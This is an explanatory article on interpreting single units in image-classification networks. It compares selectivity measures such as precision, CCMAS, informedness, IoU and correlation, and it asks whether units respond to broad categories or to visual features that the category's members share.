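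To get broader labels, the researchers allow combinations of terms and set a minimum share of the images that a label must cover. One unit of ResNet-18 had an AUC of 0.96 for "recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of the images. With a minimum of 0.5%, the label became "recreational vehicle, or truck but not pickup", with an AUC of 0.92. With a minimum of 1%, it became a broader mix of public transport and motor vehicles, and the AUC fell to 0.82. The researcher therefore partly chooses whether such a unit counts as a unit for three kinds of vehicle or for vehicles in general.

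Bykov and colleagues also tested INVERT on output units, whose correct class is known. INVERT found the correct class for 73% to 87% of them, depending on the network, compared with about 19% for Network Dissection. Every correct answer in the test is a single class, so the test cannot show whether INVERT would recognise a unit for a broader category such as "animal".

A label is also only the best match among the categories on the list. INVERT first labelled another unit of ResNet-18 "African chameleon". When the researchers added 50 images with Chinese watermarks as a new category, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

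### Placing a feature in the tree

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 examines sparse autoencoder features instead of channels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the values in one layer. It represents these values as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one image.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, list the ImageNet classes on which a feature is active and find the smallest WordNet group that contains them all. The feature's coverage is the share of that group's classes on which it is active. If a feature is active on all 130 canine classes and no others, the group is "canine" and the coverage is 1. It would not be mistaken for an animal feature, because it covers only 0.33 of the animal group (130 of 398 classes). However, a single stray class can greatly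 reduce the coverage. If the same feature is also active on teapots, the smallest group that contains both canines and teapots includes most of ImageNet, and the coverage falls below 0.2.

In layer 36 of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, Olson and colleagues found that 90 of an autoencoder's 12,288 features each completely covered a group of several classes. The groups they name are small, such as whales (two ImageNet classes) and sharks and rays (five). This is decent evidence for narrow categories but little evidence for "mammal" or "animal", which each contain hundreds of classes that a feature could miss.

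*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses only the 16 images that activate a feature most. For each pair of these images, it finds the lowest group in the tree of life that contains both species, then averages the depths of these groups. This is quick, but it places a feature too low in the tree if the top 16 images don't represent the full range that activates it. For example, it would place a unit that responds to every animal, but slightly more to dogs, at "dog".

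Other tools group units by their labels rather than by their responses. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) groups units under parent categories and reports that a more extensively trained ResNet50 has more units under "animal" and fewer under "animal parts". But these units are mostly for specific classes, so a unit for oxen is counted under "animal" even though it doesn't respond to animals in general.

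### Holes in a broad category

A unit's firing rate on a difference set is also an average, so it can hide a subgroup that the unit misses. For example, an animal unit might fire on 5% of the images in ImageNet's 59 bird classes and on 90% of all other animal images. Its rate would be 90% on both canines and mammals, 77% on all animals, and 62% on the difference set of animals that are not mammals. The unit misses almost all bird images, but the 62% rate could also come from a unit that is somewhat less reliable on all non-mammals.

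Such holes are common in sparse autoencoders, where researchers call them absorption: a broad feature stops activating when a narrower one is active. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of sparse autoencoder on image networks and also found a softer form, in which the broad feature stays active but weakens as the narrow one gets stronger. Most types produced hierarchies only two levels deep. The researchers suspect the training rule that keeps the number of active features low, because it discourages activating "animal" as well as "dog". Ordinary channels such as neuron 445 aren't trained under this rule, so holes may be rarer there.

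Grandien and colleagues built most of their hierarchies from features that are active together, and these hierarchies do not always group things by kind. One put angels under birds, probably because of the wings. Another put swimming pools and billiards under "pool", because the underlying network had learned from images with captions.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found the same problem in text. When one feature was active only where another was, the narrower one was usually not a kind of the broader one. In 87% of cases, the broader feature was active so widely that it included many unrelated things. The relation was more trustworthy when the broader feature was active on less than 1% of the text. For example, features for Reuters and CNN lay inside one for news media. "Animal" covers 40% of ImageNet's validation images, so finding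 most of a unit's responses inside it is weak evidence that the unit responds to that category.

The safest remedy is to look at every class separately. Alsallakh and colleagues arranged a unit's responses to all classes in the order of the hierarchy, so that responses to a whole group appear as an unbroken block and any class the unit misses appears as a gap. They could then see whether a unit responded to the chosen group, part of it, or a larger group containing it. For some groups, such as devices, they found no unit that responded clearly more to the group's classes than to other classes.

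## How is a unit's selectivity measured, and why do the measures disagree?

A chart of responses to all 1,000 classes is the safest way to study one unit, but nobody can compare thousands of such charts by eye. Researchers therefore reduce each unit's selectivity to a single number, but their many measures can give very different results. For example, one unit of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, scores 0.98 out of 1 for monarch butterflies if the measure is the share of monarchs among the 60 images that activate it most strongly, but 0.05 if the measure is the share of all monarch images that are among those 60.

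### Measures with a threshold

Many measures start from a threshold for the image score. An image from the category is a hit if its score is above the threshold and a miss if it isn't. An image from outside the category is a false alarm above the threshold and a correct rejection below it.

```
precision     =  hits / (hits + false alarms)
recall        =  hits / (hits + misses)
specificity   =  correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms)
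informedness  =  recall + specificity − 1
IoU           =  hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)
```

Precision depends heavily on the threshold. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues set it so high that only 60 images passed for each unit, and asked people what these images showed. If 50 of the 60 showed a lamp, the unit's precision was 0.83. Any unit above 0.75 counted as an "object detector". With this method, people have to look at only 60 images per unit, but a lamp detector could be inactive on every other lamp in the collection.

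Informedness is recall minus the unit's firing rate on all other images. It is 1 for a perfect unit and 0 for a unit that fires at the same rate on images inside and outside the class. A unit's maximum informedness is its highest value across all classes and thresholds.

IoU leaves out correct rejections, so a unit's score does not rise when it stays inactive on the thousands of images unrelated to the category. Network Dissection computes IoU from pixels instead of whole images.

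### Measures without a threshold

Other measures use the image scores directly. Below, *f* is the image score, *y* stands for images in category A, and *x* stands for images outside it. The label *c* is 1 for images in A and 0 for the rest, μ is a mean, and sd is a standard deviation.

```
CCMAS                        =  (μ_A − μ_notA) / (μ_A + μ_notA)

AUC                          =  probability that f(y) > f(x)

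localist unit                :  lowest f(y) > highest f(x)

recall at perfect precision  =  share of images y with f(y) > highest f(x)

                                mean of (f − μ_f) · (c − μ_c)
correlation                  =  -----------------------------

sd(f) · sd(c)
```

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) from neuroscience. They average a convolutional unit's activation map before calculating its CCMAS. A value of 0 means that the unit's mean activation is the same for every class, and 1 means that it is active for only one class. They warn that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low value.

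The localist test is the strictest. A unit passes it for butterflies, for example, only if every butterfly image activates the unit more than every other image does, so a single exception is enough to fail it. Some units in small recurrent networks pass. Recall at perfect precision is a graded version of the test. It measures the proportion of butterfly images that activate the unit more than every non-butterfly image does, so a localist unit scores 1.

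### A butterfly unit in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied most of these measures to the same units. They gave AlexNet about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then recorded the responses of 5,210 units in conv5, the last convolutional layer, and in fc6 and fc7, the two fully connected layers after it. For each unit's top 60 images, they took the share belonging to the most common class, using the ImageNet labels instead of asking people.

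Unit fc6.1199 has a precision of 0.98 and a CCMAS of 0.92 for monarch butterflies. By Zhou and colleagues' criterion, it is clearly a butterfly detector. But its activations for the 1,241 butterfly images are spread over its whole range. Only 59 of these images produce activations above the top-60 threshold, and 72 produce an activation of exactly zero, although they show recognisable monarchs.

The CCMAS is high because it compares only averages. A value of 0.92 means that the unit's mean activation is 24 times as high for butterfly images as for other images. But there are 580 times as many other images, so butterfly images account for only about 4% of the unit's total activation.

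High CCMAS values are also common. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units exceeded 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. An earlier version of the study, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), also reports the CCMAS for each unit's second-best class. The fc7 average was 0.85 for the best class and 0.83 for the second-best. It would be odd to call unit fc7.0 selective for maypoles, because its CCMAS was 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", and the most common class among its strongest images was the orangutan.

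Inactivity explains much of the disagreement. If a unit gives zero for nearly all images, a few strong responses can put a class far ahead of the average. A unit that responds to only one image, of a butterfly, has a CCMAS of 1. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks to increase a similar class selectivity index and found that precision did not always rise with it. They suggest that a network can maximise the index by making its units mostly inactive, without improving precision. CCMAS can also be too low. Gale and colleagues constructed a localist unit with a CCMAS of 0.06 that is highly active for every class but always slightly more active for one of them.

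None of the hidden units was localist. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for unit fc7.255, which also responds to monarchs. At least one image of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did. Gale and colleagues argue that an "object detector" should do better than that.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the output units score little better. AlexNet has an output unit trained explicitly to respond to goldfinches. In the 2019 version, Gale and colleagues found that its recall at perfect precision was only 0.084, which was among the best in a layer that averaged about 0.05. Almost all goldfinch images activated the unit strongly, but a few images of other things activated it even more. The figure rose to 0.95 only after the last step, which turns the outputs into probabilities. A hidden unit's score of 0.08 is therefore little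 reason to conclude that it isn't selective.

### An informedness of 0.82 with almost every response wrong

The maximum informedness of fc6.1199 is 0.82, yet Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above the corresponding threshold do not show monarchs. They call this figure the false alarm rate, but it is 1 minus the precision. In their methods section, they define the false alarm rate as the share of non-butterflies that are above the threshold, which can be at most 12% for this unit.

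The two figures are compatible because butterflies are so rare. If *b* is the base rate, the precision is:

```
                          recall · b
precision  =  -------------------------------------------
              recall · b + (1 − specificity) · (1 − b)
```

Suppose the unit's recall is 0.92 and its specificity is 0.90, which gives an informedness of 0.82. The unit fires on 1,142 of the 1,241 butterflies and on a tenth of the 720,295 other images, which is about 72,000. Its precision, the share of the images it fires on that are butterflies, is therefore 1.6%. For the precision to exceed 50% at this recall, the specificity would have to be above 99.8%.

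However, "more than 99%" seems slightly too high. The unit gives zero for 72 butterflies, so its recall cannot exceed 94.2%. With an informedness of 0.82, it can then fire on at most 12.2% of the other images, which means that at most 98.7% of the images it fires on are not butterflies. This doesn't change the conclusion.

The choice of threshold matters more. Informedness weights recall and specificity equally, whatever the base rate, so lowering the threshold raises informedness as long as it admits fewer than 580 other images for each additional butterfly. For a class this rare, the threshold that maximizes informedness will usually admit more images from outside the class than from within it.

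Gale and colleagues reasonably suggest that a detector should, at some threshold, have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Unit fc6.1199 has too many misses at the top-60 threshold and too many false alarms at the informedness threshold, but a threshold between the two might meet both conditions. The best F1 score over all thresholds would have been a fairer test.

### Broad categories flatter a unit

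The same arithmetic favours broad categories. In the table, recall stays at 0.92 and specificity at 0.90, and only the base rate changes. The butterfly row uses Gale and colleagues' images, and the others use ImageNet's validation set.

| Category | Base rate | Precision | Precision divided by base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.17% | 1.6% | 9.1 |
| Canine | 13% | 58% | 4.5 |
| Mammal | 21.8% | 72% | 3.3 |
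| Animal | 39.8% | 86% | 2.2 |

With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, a unit is right 2% of the time when it fires as a butterfly detector and 86% of the time as an animal detector. The last column shows the opposite pattern because a unit that fires at random already has a precision of 40% for "animal", so about 24 of its top 60 images would show animals.

A unit's precision for "animal" means little without the base rate. A mediocre unit that fires on half of the animal images and a fifth of all the others has a precision of 62%. A unit with the same rates for monarch butterflies would have a precision of only 0.4%, because far fewer of the images show them.

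### Would a good dog unit fail the same tests?

Gale and colleagues mostly tested units against single ImageNet classes. This is a serious limitation, because a unit for a broader category would do badly on every one of them. A perfect dog unit, for example, would fire on every image in the 118 dog classes and on nothing else. As a detector of Siberian huskies, it would have a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0.88, so its informedness would be 0.88. But 117 of every 118 images it fired on would show another breed, so 99.2% of its responses would be wrong. These figures are very similar to those of fc6.1199, and they can come from either a bad detector of a narrow class or an excellent detector of a broad one.

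Using ImageNet labels for the top 60 images adds to the problem. Zhou and colleagues' raters could have answered "dog" for 60 dogs of different breeds, giving a precision of 1, while ImageNet labels might give the same images a precision of 0.05.

The next table shows the measures for the invented dog unit from earlier, which fires on 90% of canines and 5% of everything else. Its image score is 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't.

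| Measure | "Siberian husky" | "Canine" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Informedness | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| CCMAS | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| IoU | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Correlation | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Precision is again highest for "animal", and recall does not distinguish "Siberian husky" from "canine". The other five measures are highest for "canine", the right answer, but informedness, CCMAS and AUC are also fairly high for "Siberian husky". Only IoU and correlation clearly rule it out. If a researcher tests only single classes, informedness and CCMAS can therefore make a dog unit look like an imprecise husky unit, and the scores would not reveal the mistake.

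For fc6.1199, at least, "butterfly" is not the missing broad category. The share of wrong images was at least 96% for every unit in the study, which means at least 24,000 false alarms for this one. Most of them cannot be butterflies, because ImageNet's five other butterfly classes have at most 6,500 training images in total. The unit also gave zero for 72 monarchs, which a butterfly unit should not do. It may still respond to something broader, such as a colour pattern or small things on flowers.

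### Three bus units

Gale and colleagues tested one slightly broader category, "bus", which covers three ImageNet classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus). Network Dissection had identified "bus" units in several networks. For three of these networks, they took the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" and computed its responses to ImageNet photographs. Two of the three networks had learned to recognise scenes from Places-365, a collection of photographs of places.

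| Network | Trained on | Precision, top 60 | CCMAS | Mean for buses | Mean for other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.52 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet | Places-365 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16 | Places-365 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 157.6 | 15.2 |

The first unit is three times as active for buses as for other images, yet none of the 60 images that activate it most shows a bus. Network Dissection could still label the unit "bus", because the method requires only an IoU above 0.04. It also uses different images and measures where in each image a unit is active, which an image score does not measure. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the images and the low threshold, but a unit with no buses among its top 60 images is not a bus detector in any ordinary sense.

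### What people saw in synthetic images

Activation maximisation uses artificial images instead of photographs. A program starts with one and changes it step by step to raise the unit's activation. Changing pixels directly tends to produce noise, so Gale and colleagues used an image generator that keeps the results realistic. They made a panel of 100 images for each unit and recruited 333 volunteers, five or six of whom judged each panel. The volunteers had to say whether the images shared an object, animal or place and, if so, name it.

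The second column gives the share of units for which at least 80% of the volunteers said yes. For these units, the last two columns show how often the volunteers' name for the unit matched the class of the photograph that activated it most strongly, and how often it matched the class with the highest CCMAS.

| Layer | Units with a clear object | Match with strongest photograph | Match with CCMAS class |
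|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 4.3% | 34% | 0% |
| fc6 | 3.1% | 23% | 19% |
| fc8 (output) | 59.3% | 95% | 95% |

The output layer results show that the method works when a unit has a clear function. In the hidden layers, people could make sense of few panels, and the names rarely agreed with the other measures. However, the conv5 percentages come from only about 11 units.

The volunteers called the synthetic images for one of those units, conv5.183, "dogs", which is a broad category. The photograph that activated the unit most strongly was of a flat-coated retriever, which fits that label, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

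These results can all be correct. The synthetic images and the strongest photograph show what activates the unit most, while CCMAS shows which class activates it most on average. A unit might respond very strongly to some dogs' faces and weakly but reliably to dark screens. The comparison also treats each breed separately against "monitor", so it cannot show whether dogs as a group activate the unit more than everything else does. Computing the CCMAS, or preferably the correlation, for all 118 dog classes together would test the volunteers' answer directly.

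### Different cut-offs, different counts

Counts of "selective" units are hard to compare across studies, even when the category is the same. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, Lado and Dobs (2025) used four common tests, each with its usual cut-off, to look for face units in a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. One test, an index, requires a unit to respond at least twice as strongly to faces as to other things. Another, d′, compares the difference between the mean responses to faces and to other things with the spread of the responses.

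When Lado and Dobs tested single positions on the activation maps, up to 20% of them were face-selective by the index, and at most 3% by any of the other three tests. When they reduced each map to one image score, d′ gave the most selective channels, up to 35%. Using the mean of the map as the score consistently gave fewer selective channels than using the maximum. So a claim that a third of a layer's channels respond to faces may depend as much on the choice of test and image score as on the network.

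### Testing the measures themselves

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ask which measures reliably pick the right name for a unit. They start with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pet" unit fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Proposed name | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
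| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As with the invented dog unit, precision does not rule out the broader name and recall does not rule out the narrower ones, so IoU is the only measure that identifies "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, which is also legitimate. They treat the name as a prediction of when the unit will fire, whereas the definitions above treat the unit as a detector of the category. What they call recall is therefore called precision here.

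The researchers turned the example into two tests. In the missing-labels test, they take the best name for a unit and randomly remove the label from half of the images that have it. This makes the name too narrow, so its score should drop. In the extra-labels test, they add the label to random images until twice as many have it, which makes the name too broad. A measure passes if its score drops for more than 90% of units in both tests. They tried 18 measures on image and language networks, and also on idealised units that match a category perfectly.

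The table shows how often the score dropped on real units. Informedness appears on their list in a rescaled form, which they call inverse balanced accuracy. The AUC in the table is the one INVERT uses, which they call inverse AUC.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% | no |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | no |
| Informedness | 64% | 99% | no |
| AUC | 53% | 100% | no |
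| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |

Only the last five of the 18 measures pass. Of these five, Gale and colleagues used only IoU, and only to choose the bus units. CCMAS was not tested, but its numerator, the difference between the two means, failed the missing-labels test.

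Base rates explain most of the failures. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the animal images, 39.8% of the total, and someone names it after a random half of them. Informedness drops from 1 to 0.75. If the unit fires on exactly one class in a thousand, the same mistake lowers informedness by only 0.0005, because the wrongly excluded images are so few compared with the correctly excluded ones. IoU drops from 1 to 0.5 in both cases. So informedness and AUC are quite usable for "animal", but they cannot reliably distinguish a rare category from a part of it.

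Real categories differ from random halves, so the researchers repeated the tests with WordNet. For output units of the network ViT-B/16, they replaced each name with its smallest broader category or its largest narrower one. The same five measures passed. In the narrower-category test, correlation dropped for every unit and IoU dropped for 92% of them.

Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but it performs far worse if the same constant is added to all of a unit's values, even though this leaves what the unit responds to essentially unchanged. They therefore also tested how well each measure picks out the correct names of units whose role is known. Correlation did best, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87. IoU and F1 each scored 0.81, AUC 0.76 and precision 0.67. Most of the units tested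 were output units, and hidden units may behave differently.

Gale and colleagues did not compute the correlation for fc6.1199, but their figures imply that it is at most about 0.4. When the label is 0 or 1, the correlation equals the difference between the two means, times √(*b*(1 − *b*)), divided by the standard deviation of the unit's values, where *b* is the fraction of images labelled 1. The difference between the means is about 37.6, the square root is 0.041, and the standard deviation must be nearly 4 or more, given how many images have a value of zero. The correlation seems a fairer summary than 0.98 or 0.05, because the unit's response is related to monarch butterflies but the unit is far from being a monarch detector.

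### Correlation needs a label for every image

Precision among the top 60 images remains popular partly because only those 60 images need to be checked. Correlation requires knowing whether each image in the dataset belongs to the category. The class labels and WordNet already provide this for "animal", but a person has to inspect every image for "fur" or "pointed ears".

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that paying three people to check every image for one unit and one proposed name would cost about $600. The answers would also be unreliable, since online workers were wrong 13% of the time in a trial with clear categories such as "lizard". If 10 out of 10,000 images belong to the category, a worker with this error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 others.

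A majority vote that an image shows something is less reliable when that thing is rare. Suppose that 1% of images show it and that two of three workers say an image does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are right is only 6%. The researchers use this probability as the label instead of the vote. They also show workers mainly images on which the unit is active and which an inexpensive image model considers likely to show the thing, then correct the result for this uneven selection. Together, these changes cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

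## Does a unit respond to the category or to looks that its members share?

Even correlation, the measure that did best in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, only shows how closely a unit's activity follows a category in a given collection of photographs. Most mammals in photographs have fur, and most furry things in them are mammals, so a unit that responds to fur will score well for "mammal" on almost any measure. Telling whether a unit responds to the category or to its usual looks requires pictures that show one without the other, such as mammals without fur or furry things that are not mammals.

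### Three claims and some hard cases

The sentence "this unit responds to mammals" can mean three things. The weakest is a preference, which means that the unit is on average more active on mammals than on other things. A stronger claim is detection, which means that the unit fires on nearly all mammals and almost nothing else. The strongest is a semantic response, which means that the unit fires because the thing is a mammal, whatever it looks like.

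Taken literally, a semantic response is impossible in an image network, because the network receives nothing but pixels. A fairer version has two parts. The unit should respond similarly to members of the category that look very different from each other, and it should stay inactive on non-members that look like members. These pictures would test it:

| Picture | Tested category | A unit that follows the category | A unit that follows looks |
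|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Mammal | fires | stays inactive, or fires on sharks too |
| Bat | Mammal | fires | may fire on the furry face but not on the wings |
| Plush dog | Dog | stays inactive | fires |
| Black silhouette of a dog | Dog | fires | fires if it responds to outlines, but not if it responds to fur |
| Husky beside a wolf | Dog | fires on the husky only | fires on both |
| Car front with headlights like eyes | Face | stays inactive | fires |

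The dolphin is probably the hardest case for a network trained on ImageNet's narrow labels. The 1,000 classes include the killer whale, which is a large dolphin, and the great white shark. Nothing in the training procedure indicates that the killer whale belongs with dogs rather than with the shark. A hidden unit could still group killer whales with dogs if they shared a visible feature, but then it would be responding to that feature. Comparing neuron 445's responses to killer whales and great white sharks would be an easy first test.

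### A sports car unit that prefers faces

Kreiman (2019) argues in *What do neurons really want?* that a preference for a category is not evidence of a semantic response. Kreiman was writing about real neurons but used a small image network to make the point.

The network had three convolutional layers and six output units, one each for biological cells, Labradors, fire ants, sports cars, roses and ice. It classified 78% of new images correctly, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Kreiman then gave it photographs of human faces and houses, which were not among its categories. A simple classifier using only the six units' activations distinguished faces from houses 86% of the time.

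The sports car unit separated faces from houses best and was more active on faces, although the Labrador unit might seem a likelier candidate because dogs have faces too. An experimenter who found a neuron like this and tested it only on faces and houses might call it a face neuron. Yet the unit's mean activation was 4.59 for sports cars and only 0.47 for faces. Kreiman found something similar in a network trained only to distinguish desks from fried rice. Its two output units were enough to tell faces from houses 73% of the time.

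This argument is convincing against small comparisons but weaker against a unit tested on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, because that test would include the sports cars and rule out "face" as the label. Kreiman's other point applies even to well-tested units. The rose unit responds to shapes that are common in ImageNet's photographs of roses, so a close-up of a pink car may activate it, and a rose without those shapes may not.

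Kreiman also examined two output units of AlexNet, for Labradors and desks, with DeepDream, a program that generates images to maximise a unit's activation. The image for the Labrador unit looked like several blurred, distorted Labradors, and it activated the unit more than any of 1,846 photographs of real Labradors. Kreiman concludes that such units respond most to complex features that are "not easily mapped onto English words".

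That conclusion seems too strong for the Labrador unit. A good Labrador detector would produce the same result, because a unit that adds up evidence for Labradors should give a higher total for a picture full of Labrador parts than for a photograph of one dog. The desk unit is a better example, because Kreiman could make out desks in its picture only after some squinting.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) found that verbal descriptions could express the preferences of most single neurons in two visual areas of the monkey brain, V1 and V4. This counts against Kreiman's remark about English words. But the descriptions mention edges, curvature, texture and colour, so they still support the view that such neurons respond to looks.

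There are two obvious replies to Kreiman. The first is that toy models are weak evidence about brains, and Kreiman agrees that neurons may carry semantic information that the models lack. This reply doesn't help with image networks, because there the models themselves are the subject. The second is that the output units correctly label photographs that the network has never processed, which takes some abstraction. Kreiman is willing to call this "concrete visual shape semantics". That isn't enough for "mammal" and "animal", though it may be for "Labrador", whose members look alike.

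Kreiman's formal definition does not help here either, because it counts a response as semantic only if standard image-recognition models cannot account for it, so no unit of such a model could qualify. In Kreiman's more useful example, a semantic neuron would respond similarly to a tennis ball and a tennis racket, which look different, and differently to a tennis ball and a lemon, which look alike.

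### Animals and objects of the same shape

One way to separate the effect of category from that of looks is to compare animals and objects that look similar. Verosky and Cheung (2024), in *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks*, used grey images of round and elongated animals and objects. Within each shape, they matched the animals and objects on simple image statistics. They used 16 different images of each item, such as a squirrel or a dolphin.

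Two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and one trained on images with captions, told animals from objects with 92–98% accuracy. A layer-by-layer comparison showed that items of the same shape produced similar activity in earlier layers, while similarity by category appeared towards the final layers.

Overall shape therefore can't explain the distinction between animals and objects in these networks. Eyes, mouths, legs and fins still could, because the matching left them in place. A further test suggests that such details matter. When Verosky and Cheung filtered the images so that only fine or only coarse detail remained, accuracy fell to 53–80% (guessing would give about 50%), and the layers grouped the items mostly by shape. People do well with such images. The drop doesn't prove that the networks lack a category independent of looks, since the filter may disrupt the early layers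 so badly that the later ones receive no useful input. All these results are for whole layers, so a single unit could behave differently.

### Objects that share parts with bodies

Some regions of the monkey brain contain neurons that respond more to bodies than to objects, although certain objects also activate them strongly. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) investigated why those objects activate them.

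They recorded from two such regions while monkeys looked at 475 images of a computer-generated monkey in many poses. Using only images of this monkey, they fitted a model for each recording site that predicted the response as a weighted sum of ResNet-50 features. They then applied the model to 6,857 objects and showed the animals those with the highest and lowest predicted responses.

A model fitted on bodies also predicted how the neurons responded to objects. Its predictions correlated significantly with the measured responses at 93.7% of the sites in one region and 95.3% in the other. The model should not have been able to do this if the neurons responded to bodies as a category. The features that objects shared with bodies were mostly parts, such as long, thin pieces that resembled arms or tails. Some sites also responded to stubby objects that resembled a crouching monkey.

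This is good evidence that looks drive much of the response, but it has limitations. The recording at each site combines the activity of several neurons. Choosing objects with extreme predictions makes a correlation easier to find than choosing objects at random. Some objects also activated a site strongly even though the researchers could find no feature that those objects shared with the bodies the site preferred.

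Face cells, which respond more to faces than to objects, are a similar case to the car front. Lappe and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that these cells also responded to objects in which people see a face. The cells kept responding after the researchers scrambled the pictures so that the face was no longer visible, which suggests that the parts mattered more than the face. The question is still open, because Shi and colleagues (2023) challenge the idea that face cells use the same code for faces and objects.

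### Textures, styles and unusual views

Texture is the most familiar example of a shared look that an image network might respond to instead of the category. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) describes an experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues (2019) combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape.

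This result is weaker evidence about units than it appears. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline. For example, a network that labels a picture with a boat's shape and a chair's texture "chair" may be using part of the chair's outline. The test also measures only the network's final answer, and hidden units can carry information about shape that does not determine that answer.

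In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tried to sort the units in a late layer of the networks into one group for content and another for style. They used pictures of scenes in various artistic styles, so that each picture had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. To check the content group, they found each picture's 99 nearest neighbours according to that group and counted how many had the same content. They then counted the same-content neighbours according to the style group and divided the first count by the second. A ratio of 1 means that the two groups match content equally well.

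In Swin-Base, the ratio was 1.02 for content and 1.10 for style, so sorting the units barely helped. Using weighted combinations of units instead raised the ratios to 5.3 and 16.1. Such combinations also worked best in VGG networks, the family that includes VGG-19. In ResNets, style was hard to separate by any method. A few units could respond to content regardless of style and still go unnoticed among hundreds of others. But if most units mix content and style, a unit that responds to dogs in photographs may well respond less to dogs in a woodcut.

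Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) came closest to a hard-case test for single units in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*. They asked how far an image can change before a unit stops responding. Their program starts with an image that activates the unit strongly, then searches for images that differ from it as much as possible at a chosen stage of the network but keep the unit's activation about the same.

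Researchers tested 77 output units of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a network. When a program maximised the pixel difference between new images and the originals, activation fell by only 34% on average, although the new images were farther from the originals than typical ImageNet photographs are from each other. These changes were mostly in brightness and contrast. Maximising the difference in a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour, and maximising it in a late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. A "cup" unit can therefore stay active across large differences in how a cup looks, as a unit for the category should.

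However, these units also respond strongly to images in which people can't find the object. The researchers asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories. People did worse on images made for an ordinary ResNet-50 than on those made for the adversarially trained one. For the ordinary network, images with large pixel changes were harder to recognise than those with large changes in a late layer. The case for calling a unit a category detector is stronger for an output unit than for any hidden unit, because training assigns each output unit a category. If even a "cup" unit responds strongly to things that people don't recognise as cups, passing a test on ordinary photographs is weak evidence that a unit detects its category in general.

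### A dog head from every side

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write in *Zoom In* that people debating what units detect often have trouble stating their exact views because they lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". The researchers spent thousands of hours studying single units, mostly in InceptionV1, and one of their examples is a unit they believe detects dog heads in any pose.

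The first standard piece of evidence is an image optimised to activate the unit, which shows dog heads, though in an anatomically impossible arrangement. Since the optimisation adds only what raises the activation, this shows that dog heads cause the response. The second is the set of photographs that activate the unit most. They also show dog heads, which makes it less likely that the unit has a second, unrelated trigger. The researchers add that a 3D model of a dog's head can provide test images from any angle.

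The more unusual evidence comes from the network's weights. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later units receive input from both and therefore respond to either direction. Units for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side of the neck. A unit that responded to any jumble of fur, eyes and snouts would not need such pathways. However, Olah and colleagues acknowledge that more direct connections bypass them, so some of the response may still come from these features regardless of their arrangement.

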